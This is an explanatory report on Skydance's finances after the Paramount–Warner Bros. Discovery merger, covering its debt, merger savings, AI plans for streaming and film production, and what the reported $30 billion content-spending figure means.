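# Skydance's AI strategy after the Paramount–Warner Bros. merger, and the reported $30 billion bet

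## The companies, the merger and the financial terms

Skydance is an American media company that owns the Paramount and Warner Bros. film studios, the streaming services Paramount+ and HBO Max, the broadcaster CBS and many cable channels, including CNN. It was formed on 6 October 2026, when Paramount completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and changed its name. David Ellison, who chairs the company and is co-chief executive with Ynon Kreiz, has made artificial intelligence a large part of his plans. On 9 November 2026 he told investors that AI could be "the biggest creative unlock in modern history", and press accounts link the plan to $30 billion. How much AI could help the company depends on its spending, its debt and the savings it has promised, most of which result from the merger.

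### From three companies to one

Paramount Global owned Paramount Pictures, CBS, Paramount+ and cable channels such as MTV and Comedy Central. Skydance Media was a much smaller production company that Ellison founded in 2010 to make films, television and games. The two merged on 7 August 2025. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the deal as an $8 billion purchase of Paramount by Skydance. The merger left Ellison in charge of the combined company, legally named Paramount Skydance Corporation. "Paramount" is the clearer name for it, because "Skydance" now means the larger company that followed.

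WarnerMedia and the cable group Discovery merged in 2022 to form Warner Bros. Discovery. The combined company owned the Warner Bros. studios, HBO and HBO Max, CNN, and channels including TNT, TBS and Food Network.

Warner's management at first preferred Netflix. On 5 December 2025 Warner agreed to sell Netflix its studios and streaming business for $27.75 a share. Three days later Paramount made a cash offer directly to Warner's shareholders of $30 a share for the whole company. Both prices come from *Paramount Skydance's $110 Billion Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised a committee of Paramount's directors. The prices are not directly comparable because Netflix's offer excluded the cable networks, which Warner's shareholders would have kept.

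Paramount also had to show that it could pay. Larry Ellison, David's father and a co-founder of the software company Oracle, personally guaranteed $40.4 billion later that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *WBD Up on Ellison's $40.4b Guarantee for Paramount's Offer* (2025). Paramount then raised its bid to $31 a share, Netflix withdrew, and Paramount and Warner signed their agreement on 27 February 2026. Paramount paid the $2.8 billion fee that Warner owed Netflix for breaking the earlier deal.

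The US Justice Department said in June that it would not intervene in the merger. A dozen Democratic state attorneys general sued to block it in the summer and settled in September. *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the company agreed in the settlement to release a minimum number of films in cinemas and to invest in production jobs in the United States. The company says it has committed to at least 30 cinema films a year, each with at least 45 days in theatres. This rules out making fewer films, the simplest way for a merged studio to cut costs, so Skydance would have to spend less per film to reduce its spending on cinema.

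### What changed between February and October

Paramount agreed to pay about $81 billion for Warner's shares. The deal's enterprise value, which adds Warner's debt and subtracts its cash, was $110 billion. The deal closed on these terms, and Warner's shareholders received $31.01666668 a share, according to Skydance's 6 October announcement, *Paramount Completes Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery*. Grantham-Philips puts the total with debt at nearly $111 billion.

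The financing moved a good deal more. In February Paramount planned to raise $47 billion by selling new Class B shares at $16.02 each to a few chosen investors. The Ellisons committed up to $46.72 billion of this. RedBird Capital Partners, a private equity firm that Gerry Cardinale founded, committed only $250 million. (Both amounts are from TradingView's *Paramount Skydance to Acquire Warner Bros. Discovery for $31 Per Share*, a summary of the company's filing.)

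The Ellisons' figure was a maximum, because the family had promised to buy only the shares that other investors didn't take. By April, the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi had committed nearly $24 billion, about half of the total, and the investment firm LionTree had also joined, according to Particle.news' *Paramount Confirms Gulf Sovereign Funds Backing for Warner Bros. Discovery Bid*. RedBird then committed another $4 billion, bringing its total to $6 billion. The $6 billion figure comes from one unnamed source cited in *RedBird Triples Commitment in Skydance to $6 Billion* (Manfredi, 2026). If the company still raised $47 billion overall, the Ellisons and the smaller investors supplied about $19 billion, well under half of what the family had promised to cover.

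The price of the new shares probably fell too, from $16.02 to $12. On 13 October, Skydance gave its existing Class B shareholders 470.7 million warrants, each for the right to buy one share at $12 until October 2036 (secwatch.observer, *Skydance completes Warner Bros. Discovery merger*, 2026). *Skydance Shares Tumble 25% After Issuing 471 Million Stock Warrants* (Manfredi, 2026) explains that the warrants offered these shareholders "similar terms" to those of the merger's equity investors. This suggests that the Ellisons, RedBird and the Gulf funds bought at $12, but the evidence is indirect.

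At $16.02 a share, $47 billion buys about 2.9 billion shares, and at $12 it buys 3.9 billion. At the lower price, the company would have issued a third more shares for the same money, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller percentage of the company. On 14 October the share price fell by a quarter, to around $6.78. At that price nobody would use a warrant, because the shares would have to rise by 77% to reach $12. Investors who paid $12 had lost more than two-fifths of their money on paper in a little over a week.

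By the time the merger closed, Paramount had raised $52 billion of new debt, close to the $54 billion temporary loan that banks had offered in February. Some of the new debt had a yield of nearly 9%. Skydance began with about $87 billion of debt, including what it took on from Warner.

### Who controls the company

The Ellison family and RedBird hold all the voting shares, and Paramount's September announcement describes RedBird as the "co-controlling shareholder". The Gulf funds also invested, but their shares carry no votes. Neither do the Class B shares publicly traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

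Paramount expected foreign investors to own 49.5% of the company (Techdirt, *Paramount Reveals Company Will Be 49.5% Owned By Foreign Investors*, 2026). It said the arrangement complied with the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters, and avoided a national-security review because each stake was non-voting and under 25%. The FCC approved the arrangement and allowed foreign ownership of up to 100% in case of later investments. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, objected that this much money could give the investors influence behind the scenes even without votes. Formally, at least, Ellison can pursue an AI strategy without the support of outside shareholders.

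Kreiz came from the toy company Mattel, which he had run since 2018. According to Paramount's announcement of 30 September 2026, *Chairman and CEO David Ellison Announces Ynon Kreiz Co-CEO*, Ellison is responsible for long-term strategy, creative direction, relationships with talent, technology and the allocation of capital. Kreiz is responsible for day-to-day management and the integration of the two businesses, and the heads of those businesses report to both men. *Who Is Skydance's New Co-CEO Ynon Kreiz?* (Manfredi, 2026) notes that his job includes finding the merger savings, which the company puts at $6 billion a year or more. Ellison is therefore responsible for the AI plan and Kreiz for the savings target, and an AI tool that makes production cheaper falls under both.

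### The three segments

Skydance (2026), in a letter to shareholders dated 9 November, divides the company into three segments.

- **Skydance Studios** makes films and television. It contains Paramount Pictures, Warner Bros. Pictures, New Line Cinema, DC Studios and Skydance Animation, along with the television producers Warner Bros. Television Group, CBS Studios and Paramount Television Studios. The company also owns a library of more than 15,000 films, which it shows on its own services and licenses to others.
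- **Skydance Direct-to-Consumer** is the streaming business, chiefly HBO Max and Paramount+. The company counts more than 200 million subscribers across its platforms. It plans to sell the two services as a bundle from early 2027 and eventually to merge them into one.
- **Skydance TV** is the traditional television business: CBS and the cable networks, with the advertising and cable fees that they bring in.

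The company wants most of its revenue and profit to come from streaming and studios by 2030, but it still depends heavily on television. This affects how much AI could reduce its costs, because a cheaper way to film a drama helps the studios and the streaming services that show it, but doesn't change the price of the rights to broadcast a football match.

### Financial terms

Six terms recur in what Skydance tells investors. The examples in the table use invented companies.

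| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content spending | All the money a media company pays to make or license films, series, news and sport | $400 million on new films, $100 million on licensed series and $500 million on sports rights come to $1 billion |
| Synergies | Costs a merged company expects to remove because it no longer needs two of something | Two firms each pay $50 million a year for payroll; after merging they pay $60 million in all, a synergy of $40 million |
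| Run-rate savings | The yearly saving once all planned cuts are in place | Cuts worth $100 million a year that begin on 1 July save $50 million in that calendar year, but the run rate is $100 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA | Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with one-off items removed by the company | Revenue of $100 million less running costs of $85 million leaves $15 million; the firm treats $5 million of redundancy pay as a one-off and reports $20 million |
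| Net leverage | Debt minus cash, divided by a year's adjusted EBITDA | Debt of $35 billion, cash of $5 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $10 billion give 3.0 |
| Free cash flow | Cash left after running costs and investment, available to repay debt | A firm takes in $100 million, pays $80 million in running costs, interest and tax, and buys $5 million of equipment, which leaves $15 million |

Adjusted EBITDA can differ greatly from ordinary profit. In the third quarter of 2026, the last before the merger, Paramount reported adjusted EBITDA of $1.0 billion and net earnings of $73 million on revenue of $7.0 billion. Interest, tax and depreciation account for part of a gap like this. Another part can come from costs that a company excludes as one-offs, which typically include redundancy pay after a merger. When a company cuts jobs, its adjusted EBITDA can therefore include the savings on wages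 but leave out the redundancy pay.

A studio pays for a film while making it, which reduces free cash flow immediately. It spreads the cost in its profit figures over the period in which the film earns revenue, and media companies normally deduct this kind of amortisation when calculating adjusted EBITDA. If AI made a film $20 million cheaper to shoot in 2027, Skydance would have the extra cash that year, but adjusted EBITDA would start to improve only when the film came out, perhaps a year or two later.

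Lenders watch net leverage, which is net debt divided by adjusted EBITDA, and Skydance has told them that its ratio will reach 3.0 by the end of 2029. Cost savings lower the ratio by raising EBITDA and by producing cash to pay down debt. For example, a company with net debt of $30 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $6 billion has net leverage of 5.0. If it cuts its yearly costs by $1 billion, the ratio drops to 4.3. If it then uses the first year's savings to repay debt, the ratio drops to 4.1, ignoring tax.

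Skydance also expects free cash flow of more than $10 billion by 2030. Its savings target is an annual run rate, so the company could meet it at the end of the third year and still have saved far less than three times that amount by then.

### Terms from film production

Generative AI models produce images, video, sound, text or code from instructions or examples. Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter after filming and combine with the camera footage. Virtual production means filming actors in front of screens that show computer-generated settings in real time, so the camera records the actors and background together.

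A production can use all three at once, for instance when a generative model makes the landscape on the screen and VFX artists correct it afterwards. But television series were using virtual production by 2019, before video generators were any good, and it can save a studio the cost of travelling to a location without any generative AI. When an executive credits "AI" or "technology" with making a shoot cheaper, the saving may have come from any of these tools.

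## August 2025 to September 2026: Paramount's first AI plans

Ellison promised to use AI before he owned Paramount. In July 2024, when he presented Skydance Media's plan to merge with Paramount, he said the company had to become a "tech hybrid", Fortune (2024) reported. In his slides, he promised investors that AI tools would "enhance creativity while driving production efficiencies", according to The Ankler's *Why Did WBD Mention AI 8 Times in One Call?* He has continued to say that AI will help with both creativity and efficiency, usually mentioning creativity first.

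Ellison gave more detail on 10 November 2025, on Paramount's first earnings call under his management. When an analyst asked for concrete examples of how technology would help an entertainment company, he discussed streaming systems and accounting software before turning to AI, according to AlphaStreet's *Paramount Skydance Corp (PSKY) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He expected AI to improve search and recommendations on the streaming services and to make the whole business more efficient. For films and series, he called it a tool that lets artists "iterate more quickly", but he didn't name a production that was using it.

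TheWrap's *Paramount Posts Q3 Loss of $257 Million in First Earnings Post-Skydance Deal* lists both AI and virtual production among the tools management planned to use. Ellison didn't mention virtual production on the call, so his remark about iterating more quickly was only about AI.

Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Laura Friedman, both California Democrats, then asked how Paramount would avoid displacing workers. Ellison (2026) replied in a letter of 28 February that an AI task force of intellectual property, labour, legal and technology specialists reviewed each use of AI against the law and the company's union contracts. He contrasted this with Netflix, which he said had gone "all in" on AI. Two days later, he told investors on a merger call that AI would be a tool for the artist, "never as a replacement for storytellers" or filmmakers, according to the transcript on Paramount's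 website (Paramount, 2026). The politicians had asked about workers in general, but this assurance didn't cover employees such as accountants and programmers, and Ellison didn't promise that nobody would lose a job to AI.

### One system for three streaming services

Paramount's most concrete technology project was merging the systems behind Paramount+, Pluto TV and BET+. Paramount+ and BET+ charge subscriptions, while Pluto is free and carries advertising. Each had its own software for accounts, video, recommendations and adverts, and the three ran on two cloud providers. Jeff Shell, then Paramount's president, complained on the November call that the company couldn't even upgrade a Pluto viewer to Paramount+.

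A shared system would let Paramount combine its viewer data from different services. Recommendation software learns from what people watch, so a viewer's history on Pluto could help it choose what to suggest on Paramount+. According to TheWrap's *Is Paramount Buying WBD?*, the company also hoped to make the services more consistent to use and place adverts better across them.

In November 2025, Ellison's deadline was around the middle of 2026. He repeated it in March and again on 4 May, in Paramount's *FQ1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), but the company missed it. By 4 August, only Pluto's web version was known to be running on the new system, as it had been since 30 June. Ellison now expected to finish by the end of the summer. He described this as on track in Paramount's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), although it was up to three months later than his original deadline. It isn't clear whether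 Paramount met the second date.

A few months' delay is ordinary for a project like this, but Skydance now has to do something similar with HBO Max. Ellison described the merged system as "getting us to the starting line", because engineers would improve recommendations and advertising afterwards.

### Tools, suppliers and hires

Oracle, which Ellison's father co-founded, supplied another large part of the plan. Paramount was moving its finances and other office functions to Oracle Fusion, an enterprise resource planning system, which keeps a company's accounts, purchasing and similar records in one place. Ellison compared it to a pilot's instruments because managers would see sooner how the business was doing. In May the company expected to finish by early 2027, but by August it expected to finish by the end of 2027.

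Paramount paid Oracle $2 million between the August 2025 merger and its November results, TheWrap reported. That money went on software support and database licences, so it doesn't show what the Fusion project will cost.

In August, chief operating officer Andy Gordon attributed roughly $200 million of savings to the Oracle move, the merger of the streaming systems and lower spending on cloud providers, none of which requires generative AI.

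The May call was more specific about AI itself. Executives named at least six uses, though they gave figures for only one.

| Tool or use | Purpose | Results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision+ | Targets adverts using Paramount's own data and data from other companies | Efficiency "above benchmarks", with no figures |
| "Agentic data warehouse" | Apparently a store of company data that AI agents can search and use, partly to serve advertisers | Faster work, with no figures |
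| AI-driven artwork | Varies the pictures that promote a title to suit each viewer | Still in development |
| AI-driven QA (quality assurance) | Apparently checks adverts, since Ellison mentioned it while discussing advertising | "Really impactful", with no figures |
| Coding assistants | Help engineers to write software | About 80% of the engineering organisation used them, and approval times fell by more than half |
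| AI "pods" | Teams that redesign work in finance, human resources and operations around AI | Just starting |

None of these makes any part of a film or series. The coding figures measure use and speed, not how much money Paramount saved. In August, Ellison put the average gain in programming at about 50%. If that means engineers complete 50% more work in the same time, each project takes a third less time, not half. He seemed to be describing what the technology makes possible, not a result that Paramount had measured.

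The company also hired from technology firms. Dane Glasgow came from Meta to improve the streaming product, and new advertising staff came from Amazon, Google and Roku, among others. Dennis Cinelli, who became finance chief in early 2026, had held the same job at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. He had earlier worked at companies including Uber and GE, according to Paramount's *FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026).

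On the March merger call, Ellison said he planned to multiply the engineering headcount by ten. He didn't give a starting number or a date, so it's hard to tell whether he meant hundreds of engineers or thousands. Two months later, Cinelli reported that first-quarter expenses were lower than planned, mainly because of slower hiring. He didn't say which jobs this affected.

Ellison's ideas for AI on screen were further from being products. On the August call, he imagined his daughter having a ten-minute conversation with a character from *PAW Patrol*, and *Star Trek* fans making their own clips set on the Enterprise. He also argued that lower costs could bring back films like the first *Terminator*, which he said James Cameron made for a little over $4 million and which he thought would be hard to get made today. In the same answer, he predicted that audiences would pay a premium for "handcrafted"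 storytelling in a world of "AI slop". He said Paramount would pursue both AI and handcrafted storytelling.

### Making a film "15 times, 20 times"

At a finance conference in March 2026, Ellison said a studio would tell better stories if it could "make the movie 15 times, 20 times, get that audience feedback". He appeared with RedBird's Gerry Cardinale, one of his investors and directors. *David Ellison's AI Plan* (Barmack, 2026) quotes the remark from a transcript on Paramount's website. Skydance declined to comment to Barmack.

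The remark leaves open what a "time" is. Ellison might have meant 20 alternatives that a studio tests side by side, or one version that it revises 20 times. He presumably didn't mean 20 finished films, because shooting even two would nearly double the cost. A rough version made with generative AI is the more plausible reading, and a test of alternatives would then go something like this:

1. **Script.** The writers mark the places where the story could go differently, such as the ending or the fate of a character. Five either-or choices already give 32 possible films, so somebody has to decide which 20 are worth making.
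2. **Scenes.** Storyboard artists break the script into shots, and a generative model turns each one into moving images with temporary voices and music. A feature film usually has more than a thousand shots, and the characters have to look the same in all of them.
3. **Cuts.** An editor assembles the versions. They share most of their scenes, so the second version costs far less than the first.
4. **Panels.** A research firm recruits viewers and shows each of them one version. Nobody can judge a second version fairly after learning the plot from the first. With 100 viewers for each version, 20 versions need 2,000 people.
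5. **Decision.** The director and the studio look at the scores and comments. They can choose a version, combine parts of several, rewrite the script and test again, or abandon the film.

Studios already do parts of this. In a test screening, a recruited audience watches a nearly finished film, fills in a questionnaire and says whether it would recommend the film to friends. The studio learns how people react to the real film with its real actors, but only after spending most of the budget. In a famous example, test audiences for Paramount's *Fatal Attraction* (1987) disliked the original ending, in which Glenn Close's character kills herself, and the studio paid to shoot a new one.

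An animatic comes much earlier. Artists film a storyboard in sequence and add temporary dialogue and sound, which shows whether the story makes sense and where it drags. Animation studios rework their animatics repeatedly because finished animation is expensive. Their viewers are mostly filmmakers, who are used to imagining the finished film from drawings. Ellison's proposal would in effect make animatics watchable for ordinary viewers, so that studios could test them as they now test nearly finished films.

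The studio Lionsgate has also considered using generated scenes, but to sell a film before it is shot. In a *New York* magazine feature by Lila Shapiro, quoted by Longreads, Lionsgate's Michael Burns asks the AI company Runway to generate a trailer from the script of such a film. Test screenings are a harder use, because the panel has to react to the rough version much as audiences will later react to the real film, whereas a buyer at a film festival only has to believe that the film will sell.

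### Would the rough version predict the finished film?

It would probably predict reactions to the story better than reactions to the acting. Viewers of a rough version can say whether they followed the plot, when they got bored and whether the ending satisfied them, but they can't judge a performance that no actor has given yet. This matters most for films that depend on their cast. A joke that falls flat in a synthetic voice might work with a good comic actor, and viewers can't tell from generated faces whether two stars will be convincing as a couple. Some viewers may also mark a version down because it looks generated. If they penalise every version equally, the ranking would still hold, but the scores would no longer show how well the film would do.

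Chance can also make one version look better than the rest, and the effect grows with the number of versions tested. Suppose that all 20 are equally good and that 60% of the public would recommend each of them. With 100 viewers per version, the top score would average about 69%, purely because of who happened to attend. A studio that trusted this score would think it had found a much better film. Testing the winner again on new viewers would reveal the mistake.

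The studio's gain also depends on the correlation between a version's score when rough and the score it would get as a finished film. A correlation of 1 means the rough scores predict the finished ones perfectly, and 0 means they are useless. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 1, the version with the highest rough score out of 20 would on average be 1.87 standard deviations better as a finished film than a version picked at random (a standard deviation is the typical spread between versions). With a correlation of 0.3, the gain falls to 0.56. A studio that tested only three versions, but made them good enough to reach a correlation of 0.7, would gain 0.59.

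So a few convincing versions could be worth more than 20 crude ones. Few films, if any, have gone through both stages, and probably no one knows the real correlation yet.

Ellison's best defence is that the rough version only has to improve on how studios approve films now, not match a test screening. Studios decide on the basis of a script, a cast, a budget and the results of similar films, and they often get it wrong. A rough version would also inform the decision while changes are still cheap. If versions and panels cost, say, $2 million per film, the bill for 30 films a year would be $60 million, which the studio would recover by avoiding a single loss of that size. But Skydance has committed to releasing at least 30 films a year, so it would have to replace any film it abandoned. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from fixing weak films before shooting them.

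### What directors and unions could object to

Barmack predicts that every union and director will oppose the use of AI as a "tastemaker". That is probably too strong, since a director who can't decide between two endings might welcome the test. The test fits Ellison's description of AI as a tool for artists if the director orders the versions and has the last word, but not if executives use the scores to overrule the director.

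Directors have some reason to worry. The Directors Guild's contract gives them the right to prepare the first cut of a film, but that right loses much of its value if a panel has chosen the story before shooting begins. Audience testing has also misled studios. After poor previews of *Blade Runner* (1982), its backers added a voice-over and a happier ending. Ridley Scott's later versions removed both, and most critics prefer them.

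Writers could ask who writes the 20 variations and whether the studio pays for each as a draft. Actors could object if a model imitates their faces or voices, perhaps before they have accepted the part. The threat is more direct for storyboard and previsualisation artists, who make the rough versions now. By Ellison's account to Congress, the company's task force would have to check all of this against the union contracts before a test went ahead.

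Paramount may now be testing films earlier, though not necessarily with AI. Cinelli said in August that the company had adopted a more "data-driven approach" to approving, marketing and distributing films, and that each dollar of marketing was bringing in 11% more at the box office than in 2025. Better films would also have raised that figure. In its November shareholder letter, Skydance listed "testing earlier" and "real-time market data" among the methods it was bringing from Paramount to Warner's film studio. The passage doesn't mention AI, and "testing earlier" could mean showing audiences an unfinished cut a few months sooner. Skydance also expected Paramount's 2026 films to earn over $500 million more in lifetime profit than its 2025 films, but Paramount was releasing 15 films instead of eight.

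## October to December 2026: what the $30 billion figure refers to

Skydance plans to spend more than $30 billion on content in 2027. That figure isn't a budget for AI, and the company hasn't announced one. Ellison gave the figure on 8 December 2026 at a UBS media conference in New York, according to Inquisitr's *Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery to spend more than $30 billion on content* (2026).

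Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools, drew that account from reports in TheWrap, Variety and Deadline. The story quotes Ellison on several subjects but paraphrases his remark about the $30 billion, so his exact words are uncertain. He could have been describing a firm budget or giving a round minimum.

AI probably became attached to the figure because Ellison talked about both at the conference, and a short summary could easily combine them. He called AI "one of the greatest unlocks for creativity in modern history", nearly repeating what he had told investors on 9 November. No trade report from November appears to offer evidence of a $30 billion AI budget. *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden* (Lang, 2026), written the day after the November call, connects the AI plan to the debt and to the $6 billion a year that the company hopes to save.

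Skydance also couldn't easily afford to spend $30 billion on AI. It had $10 billion in cash at the end of September, and it is targeting free cash flow of a little over $10 billion a year by 2030. A $30 billion AI budget would use up about three years of that cash flow, all of which lenders expect to go towards the debt.

### Revenue, share price and the $40 billion

Two other Paramount figures are easy to confuse with this one. S&P Global's *Media Quick Take* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Ellison repeated a forecast of $30 billion in revenue for that year. The forecast covered Paramount alone. The company's first cash offer to Warner's shareholders, in December 2025, was $30 a share.

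The $40 billion figure is harder to explain because it also describes content spending. It comes from the company's launch event on 6 October, which Cheng, Taylor and colleagues covered in *Over 30 Movies, a $40 Billion Content Spend and So Much Debt* (2026). Skydance doesn't seem to have explained why Ellison used a figure $10 billion lower two months later. "More than $30 billion" is technically true of $40 billion, but few people would describe it that way.

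The two amounts may cover different periods. For instance, at a hypothetical $32 billion a year, Skydance would spend $40 billion in the 15 months from October 2026 to the end of 2027. There is no evidence that anyone at the event meant that period.

Ellison may also have left out sports rights in December. Skydance's four largest sports contracts together probably cost about $5 billion a year, which would explain half of the gap, and smaller contracts might explain more.

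A third possible explanation is accounting, because a studio pays for a film before it deducts the cost from its profits. This makes little difference when spending is steady. A studio that makes one $100 million film every year pays out $100 million and deducts about $100 million, mostly for earlier films. The two totals differ more when spending rises quickly, and Skydance is increasing its output, but extra films alone couldn't produce a $10 billion gap. The merger might add more to the gap, because a company that buys a film library records it at its current value and deducts that value over the following years. Its accounts then show a large content cost for films that someone else paid for long ago. But companies usually leave this cost out when they discuss spending with investors, so it is a weak explanation.

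As a yearly amount for content, $30 billion fits the company's accounts better than $40 billion. Paramount expected a profit of $3.9 billion on revenue of $30 billion in 2026, which implies running costs of about $26 billion. Warner had revenue of roughly $37 billion in 2025 and adjusted EBITDA of nearly $9 billion, which implies costs of around $28 billion. Together, the two companies would cost about $54 billion a year to run, including content. If content took $40 billion, only $14 billion would remain for marketing, technology, offices and everything else. Kreiz told the UBS conference that the $6 billion savings target doesn't include content, so the company would have to cut those other costs by more than 40%. If content took $30 billion, the cut would be 25%, which is still severe but much more plausible.

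### Netflix and Disney

On the first day, Skydance's leaders promised staff that they would invest heavily, as the title of Manfredi's *Skydance CEOs Tease 'Aggressive' Content Investment, 'Difficult Decisions' to Come* (2026) indicates. Two days later, The Ankler asked in *David Ellison's Promise to Outspend Netflix and Disney* (2026) how the company could make more content, cut $6 billion and reduce its debt ratio at once.

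Judging by total spending alone, Ellison can probably keep the promise. Disney told investors in late 2025 that it would spend about $24 billion on content in its 2026 financial year, and Netflix planned to spend about $20 billion in 2026. To match $30 billion in 2027, Disney would have to raise its spending by a quarter and Netflix by half.

However, the comparison overstates how much of Skydance's spending viewers will see on its streaming services. Netflix spends most of its money on films and series for one service. Skydance also has to fill the schedules of CBS and more than 50 cable networks, whose audiences are shrinking, and pay for news at both CBS and CNN. Disney is more similar, since it owns the broadcaster ABC and the sports network ESPN, and its $24 billion includes sport.

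Skydance's studios also make series for other companies, such as *Ted Lasso*, which Warner Bros. Television makes for Apple. Skydance may count the cost of producing a series like this as content spending even though its own subscribers can't watch it. The buyer also counts the fee it pays as content spending, so the same series can appear in two companies' totals.

It's also unclear how much of the $30 billion is new spending. Paramount and Warner both spent heavily on content before they merged, so the merged company could outspend Netflix just by combining their existing budgets.

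### What the content budget buys

Skydance hasn't published a breakdown of the $30 billion into sport, series, films, news and licensing. The best available guide to its priorities is Paramount's November 2025 promise to spend more than $1.5 billion extra on programming in 2026. *The company plans multibillion dollar costcutting measures* (2025), from the City University of New York's journalism school, describes this as money for original shows, alongside an increase to 15 films a year. It also quotes Dan Rayburn, an independent media analyst, who complained that "we don't know what that $1.5 billion is being directed towards".

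Sport may have taken most of the extra $1.5 billion. PPC Land's *paramount reports third quarter earnings with streaming growth targets* lists the rights to the mixed martial arts league Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) first among the investments, along with a boxing agreement and deals with the creators of *South Park* and with the Duffer Brothers, who made *Stranger Things*. Paramount agreed to pay $7.7 billion for seven years of the UFC, an average of $1.1 billion a year. If it paid the average in the first year and the $1.5 billion included that whole payment, the UFC alone took up to 73% of the extra money.

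Skydance has other sports contracts of a similar size. Press reports put CBS's 2021 contract with the National Football League at about $2.1 billion a year, and a renegotiation would probably raise the price. CBS and Warner's Turner channels, which now have the same owner, pay about $1.1 billion a year for the men's college basketball tournament. Turner's baseball rights cost about $500 million a year. With the UFC, these contracts come to nearly $5 billion a year, about a sixth of $30 billion, not counting ice hockey, European football, golf and other college sports.

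| Type of content | What is known about the cost | What AI production tools could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | Nearly $5 billion a year for the four contracts above; no total | Graphics, highlights and some camera work, but not the fee for the rights |
| Series | No total | Visual effects, sets, location shooting and editing, but not the price of the story or most of what a star earns |
| Cinema films | No total; at least 30 releases a year | Much the same as for series, with more to save on films that rely on effects |
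| News | No total | Transcription, graphics and editing, but not the work of finding out what happened |
| Licensed films and series | No total | Dubbing and subtitles, but not the licence fee |

Sports rights are the clearest case of a cost that production tools can't reduce, because the price depends on what rival broadcasters will bid, not on what the broadcast costs to make. AI could even raise the price. If every studio saved money on drama, they would all have more to bid for the same National Football League rights.

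Licence fees work similarly in the short run. When Skydance buys an existing series from another company, somebody has already paid to make it, and the seller charges whatever the market allows. If AI eventually made new series much cheaper to make, buyers might pay less for old ones, but that would take years and would also reduce what Skydance earns by licensing its own library.

This leaves the films and series that the company makes itself. Ellison talks most about cinema films, but they may be a small share of the total. If the average film cost $80 million to make, 30 of them would cost $2.4 billion, or 8% of $30 billion. Even at $160 million each, the share would be 16%. (Neither figure includes advertising, which studios normally count as marketing.) Series for television and streaming probably cost Skydance much more in total, since it has to supply two large streaming services and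 a national broadcaster all year round. A tool that made drama series 10% cheaper could therefore save more than one that did the same for films, although most series have smaller effects budgets, which leaves less for the tools to replace.

### Spending on AI itself

Skydance hasn't disclosed how much it spends on AI or how much it expects to gain from it. Lang notes that the company hasn't specified AI's share of the $6 billion, and that Ellison indicated its forecasts leave out any savings from AI in film production. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a return on the investment.

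Some of the AI spending may well be included in the $30 billion. When a film's producers pay for a video generator, or hire an effects company that uses one, the cost goes into the film's budget and counts as content spending. It would be very hard to separate afterwards, because an effects company might quote $5 million for a sequence without saying how much of the work it did with AI.

Other AI costs would fall outside the content budget. Barmack expects Ellison's AI plan to begin in the back office, and software for accountants or programmers is an ordinary running cost. These sums are probably small next to $30 billion. If Skydance had 5,000 engineers and paid $500 a month for each one's coding tools, it would spend $30 million a year, a thousandth of the content budget. Heavy use of AI agents could cost ten times as much, which would still be only 1% of that budget.

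Even a generous AI programme could cost Skydance a few hundred million dollars a year, a serious commitment for a media company but far less than $30 billion. Content is the larger financial risk. Skydance owes $87 billion and is spending heavily on films, series and sport. If audiences don't want them, savings from cheaper software won't cover the loss.

### At least 30 films a year

Before the merger closed, Ellison told about 200 people at the Steven J. Ross Theater, including the heads of Warner's film studio, that the combined studios would release 30 films a year in cinemas, Screen Daily reported. He had already promised Congress, in *David Ellison Letter to Rep. Friedman and Sen. Schiff* (Ellison, 2026), that the company would expand Paramount's cinema releases, keep licensing films and shows from both studios, and keep buying content from outside producers. The September settlement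 with the states then made a minimum number of releases a legal obligation.

Releasing 30 films a year would be an increase of more than half over 2025, when Paramount released eight and Warner about 11. Paramount's increase to 15 in 2026 is the best evidence that Ellison means what he says, but Warner would need to release another 15.

A studio can also reach 30 films without making all of them itself. In its November letter to shareholders, Skydance counts six releases in the last two months of 2026, including *Focker-in-Law*, which Paramount distributes only outside the United States. Distributing another company's film costs much less than making one, and Ellison has promised to buy from outside producers. Such films would give cinemas something to show but create fewer jobs at Skydance's own studios. Whether they count towards the minimum depends on the wording of the settlement.

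Scheduling is another difficulty. With 30 films a year and at least 45 days in cinemas for each, Skydance would have between three and four films in their cinema-only period at any time. These would compete for screens and advertising with each other and with Disney's and Universal's films. The letter names nine films for 2027, and three of them (*A Quiet Place Part III*, *Man of Tomorrow* and *A Minecraft Movie Squared*) open in July. A horror film and a children's film can open close together without much harm because they attract different people. But studios try not to put two expensive films for the same audience close together, and avoiding this gets harder as the number of films grows.

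Warner's recent results are a more immediate worry. Many of its films failed in 2026, and Scott (2026) warns in *Skydance Inherited Massive Flops From Warner Bros. Deal* that 2027 may be no better. Skydance expects Warner's poor film results in the last quarter of 2026 to outweigh the improvement at Paramount. Michael De Luca and Pamela Abdy, who ran Warner's film studio, have since left to set up a film label at Netflix, and some of the directors who liked working with them may follow.

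At the UBS conference, Ellison blamed budgets, saying both studios had made films that cost too much for the audience they could expect. He said Skydance would now apply the discipline it had used at Paramount. If he is right about the cause, the company can release more films and lose less money, provided that many of them are cheap. But budgets may not be the whole problem, because a studio has to guess the size of a film's audience when it approves the budget. A film that looked sensibly priced at that point can still fail.

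Past mergers also give cinema owners reason to doubt the promise. After Disney bought most of 21st Century Fox in 2019, the combined company released far fewer films than the two had released separately. The merger wasn't the only cause, since the pandemic closed cinemas a year later and Disney moved some films to streaming. But a company that owns two studios needs fewer films from each to fill its release calendar. Skydance has a stronger financial motive to cut back than Disney had. *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that experts doubt the company can meet its targets without making further cuts or selling parts of the business.

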